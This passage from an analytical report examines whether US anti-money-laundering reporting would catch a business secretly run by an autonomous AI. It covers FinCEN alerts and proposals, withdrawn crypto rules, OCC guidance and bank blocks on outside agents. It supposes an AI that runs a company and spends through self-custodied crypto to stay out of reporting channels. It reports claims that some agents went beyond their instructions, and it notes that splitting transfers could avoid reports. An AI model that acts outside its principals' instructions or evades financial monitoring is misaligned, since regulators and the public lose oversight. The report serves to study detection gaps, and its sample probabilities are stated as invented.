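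FinCEN asked banks filing a related SAR to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in both the field for notes to FinCEN and the narrative, where the bank explains its suspicion. An investigator can then find all the reports that contain the term with one search, without first needing a person's name.

FinCEN doesn't appear to have replaced the alert. Its list of publications through September 2025 includes later notices on subjects such as cartels, oil smuggling and sextortion, but none on deepfakes. The June 2026 advisory on workers without authorization also deals with stolen Social Security numbers, but it has its own key term.

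The deepfake label would identify some businesses in the false identity variant. A bank should use it if it notices that an AI made the driver's license of an invented owner. But the label describes how someone made the document, not who runs the account. It also applies to a human thief who forges a license with an image generator, and it misses an AI that runs a company for a real owner or behind a front with a genuine license.

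### Less attention to low-risk customers

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a fundamental reform of the anti-money-laundering programs that banks and other firms must run. Under the proposal, banks would shift attention and resources from lower-risk customers and activities to higher-risk ones. A year earlier, the Treasury Secretary had said he wanted rules that "explicitly permit financial institutions to de-prioritize lower risks."

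The programming business would probably count as low risk because it is a small American company with a US owner, regular clients, electronic payments and no cash. A bank that followed the proposal might set its software to ignore small changes in such an account, or close the alerts after a quicker review.

The proposal would also make a bank less likely to be penalized for missing a crime. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that if a bank has set up a proper program, FinCEN generally wouldn't take enforcement action unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Other bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action. In effect, FinCEN would accept that even a good program will miss some illegal transactions. Some banks and trade groups had asked for this kind of assurance in comments on an earlier version in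 2024, arguing that an effective program needn't be perfect.

There is a good case for moving banks' attention toward cartels and terrorists. Banks have limited staff, and investigating a harmless software company leaves them less time to investigate a fentanyl ring. FinCEN already seems to reserve its penalties for major failures. In fiscal 2025 it issued three, totaling more than $1.3 billion, to a bank, a cash-handling company and a casino business. But such a reform will also move attention away from quiet businesses with satisfied clients.

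One part of the proposal could instead make detection more likely. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether it uses innovative tools such as AI. Better software might detect that a customer's replies, invoices and login times all look automated, though it would be most useful if the bank wanted to find this out.

Comments on the proposal closed on June 9, and FinCEN still hadn't adopted it in October.

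### Banks and outside agents

Large US banks have been trying to keep customers' AI agents out of their systems. At JPMorgan Chase's earnings discussion on October 13, 2026, chief executive Jamie Dimon described the bank's policy of blocking outside agents from directly accessing accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Morgan Stanley also blocks them (Dunya News, 2026, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*). So does the brokerage Charles Schwab, whose chief executive, Richard Wurster, said he gets a daily count of blocked agents and that the number isn't large.

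Later that month, the news site Axios reported that some agents had reached customers' accounts and seemed to go beyond their instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

These blocks show that banks can sometimes tell when software is operating an account. But the banks are looking for security risks, and what they find may not be reportable. A person in the industry told Dunya News that banks usually flag and block transactions by agents that use a customer's own login, but can't treat those transactions as unauthorized if the customer shared her password. The block inconveniences an informed owner but doesn't start a criminal case. She can move to a firm that welcomes agents, such as Meow Technologies, and the stricter bank would then have one fewer AI-run account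 to monitor.

An agent that gets past the block may leave other traces. The Institute for Financial Integrity recommends tracking typing speed, mouse movements and the pattern of each session, which are hard to fake. A bank that tracked these might notice that nobody types in the account. But if its security team learns this and its compliance team handles SARs, neither may have all the relevant information. The institute advises banks to have these teams work together and combine their data.

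The OCC's (2026) new guide for bank examiners, issued on November 4, is mainly about banks' own use of AI, which the agency calls "super intelligence", a term from a recent presidential order. Its sixteen components cover subjects such as human oversight, testing and cybersecurity. The main principle is that a bank's controls could be stricter where a mistake would do more harm. The OCC's example is that a simple program with permission to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

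The OCC applies that principle to the bank's systems, though it would also fit customers' agents well, since the programming AI matters because it can spend $12,000 a month, not because it is clever. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) mentions outside agents only under operational resilience, a bank's ability to cope with failures, where a bank's plans "may address" external agents that use its channels. The purpose of those plans is to keep the bank running rather than to find out who controls an account.

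The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The guide isn't binding, but banks usually follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). The OCC's approach gives banks no new reason to report a customer for using an AI.

### Where nobody has a duty to report

The wallet-only AI may never deal with a firm that has to file SARs. Suppose it sells software for bitcoin, which has no issuer, and spends the bitcoin on servers. Neither its clients nor the computing companies that supply the servers have a duty to report. Anyone can see the payments on the blockchain, the public record of transactions, but it shows only addresses and amounts, not names or reasons.

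A client may have bought her bitcoin on an exchange, which does have a duty to report. However, the exchange sees a known customer spend $1,200 of her own money. That payment isn't suspicious, and it is below the exchange's reporting minimum. The exchange would learn more if the AI sold $12,000 of bitcoin there each month, but an AI that can pay all its costs in cryptocurrency doesn't need to.

FinCEN had considered collecting more information in this area, but dropped three proposals in the autumn of 2026:

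- **Self-custodied wallets.** A 2020 proposal would have made banks and exchanges keep records of customers' transactions above $3,000 with wallets that no financial firm controls, and report those above $10,000. A report would not have required any suspicion.
- **Mixers.** A 2023 proposal would have required extra records and reports on transactions linked to mixing services such as Tornado Cash.
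- **Cross-border transfers.** Another 2020 proposal would have lowered the amount at which firms must record and pass on identifying details from $3,000 to $250 for transfers into or out of the US, and made clear that this covers cryptocurrency.

FinCEN withdrew the first two on October 5, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda and a wish for "fit-for-purpose" rules on digital assets (FinCEN, 2026). The wallet rule had been pending for almost six years (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). FinCEN withdrew the third in November, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

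The wallet proposal could have affected an AI that used exchanges. If the AI's helper sent $12,000 from her exchange account to its wallet in one transfer, the exchange would have had to report it. She could have avoided the report by splitting the transfer, but splitting is itself a reason for suspicion. The cross-border proposal would have attached a name to a $1,200 payment from a foreign client if it went through a bank or exchange. Neither proposal would have applied to a payment straight from a client's own wallet to the AI's, because no financial firm is involved. The withdrawals therefore change very little for the most independent kind of AI.

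### What would a report reveal?

Suppose a bank does notice something and files. Its report will name a suspected offense and, if possible, a suspect. It won't necessarily mention AI, because the bank may not know that one is involved. These are some likely examples:

| What the bank notices | What it would probably report | What an investigator would look for |
|---|---|---|
| A forged driver's license | False identity, perhaps with the deepfake term | The forger |
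| Logins from a data center at all hours | A stolen password or a remote worker under a false name | A thief, or a North Korean programmer |
| Most of the income goes to a man who isn't on the ownership form | A hidden owner | The man |
| Strangers' money comes in and soon goes out | An unlicensed money transmission business | The owner and her customers |

Even if everything in the four reports is accurate, an investigator might close the case without learning that an AI chose the clients, set the prices and spent the money. She is looking for a human suspect, and if she finds one, she has little reason to ask who wrote the code. If she finds no one, the case looks like another fraud by someone who concealed their involvement.

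The second row is the most promising, because the evidence is about how someone uses the account. An investigator who asks for the login records and sees that the "programmer" is active around the clock might work out that it is an AI. But it was employers who caught many of the North Korean workers.

The bank could also write "the customer appears to be using an AI agent" in the narrative. That would help anyone who read the report, but other banks might write "bot", "automation" or "scripted activity" for the same thing, so a search for one term would miss the others. FinCEN could easily create a standard label, as it did for deepfakes, but the label would appear only in reports that banks had some other reason to file.

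A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. With a 20% chance of each of five independent offenses, the chance that a business commits at least one was 67%. Suppose that a bank notices and reports 10% of the businesses that do. The chance that a given business both commits an offense and ends up in a report is then:

$$0.67 \times 0.10 \approx 0.07$$

That is about 7%, or 67 businesses in every 1,000. Like the 20%, the 10% is an invented figure. If investigators followed up on 4% of the reports, as in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, they would look into fewer than three of the 1,000 businesses.

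The calculation also assumes that banks notice every kind of offender equally often, which is unlikely. In the earlier case, 10% of businesses have a hidden person behind them who commits all five offenses, and another 40% commit at least one offense without such a person. Suppose that banks notice 30% of the first group, because false names leave traces, and 3% of the second. They would then report 4.2% of all businesses, 3% from the first group and 1.2% from the second. About seven in ten reports would therefore concern a business with a hidden person behind it, and would lead investigators to that person whether or not anyone noticed the AI.
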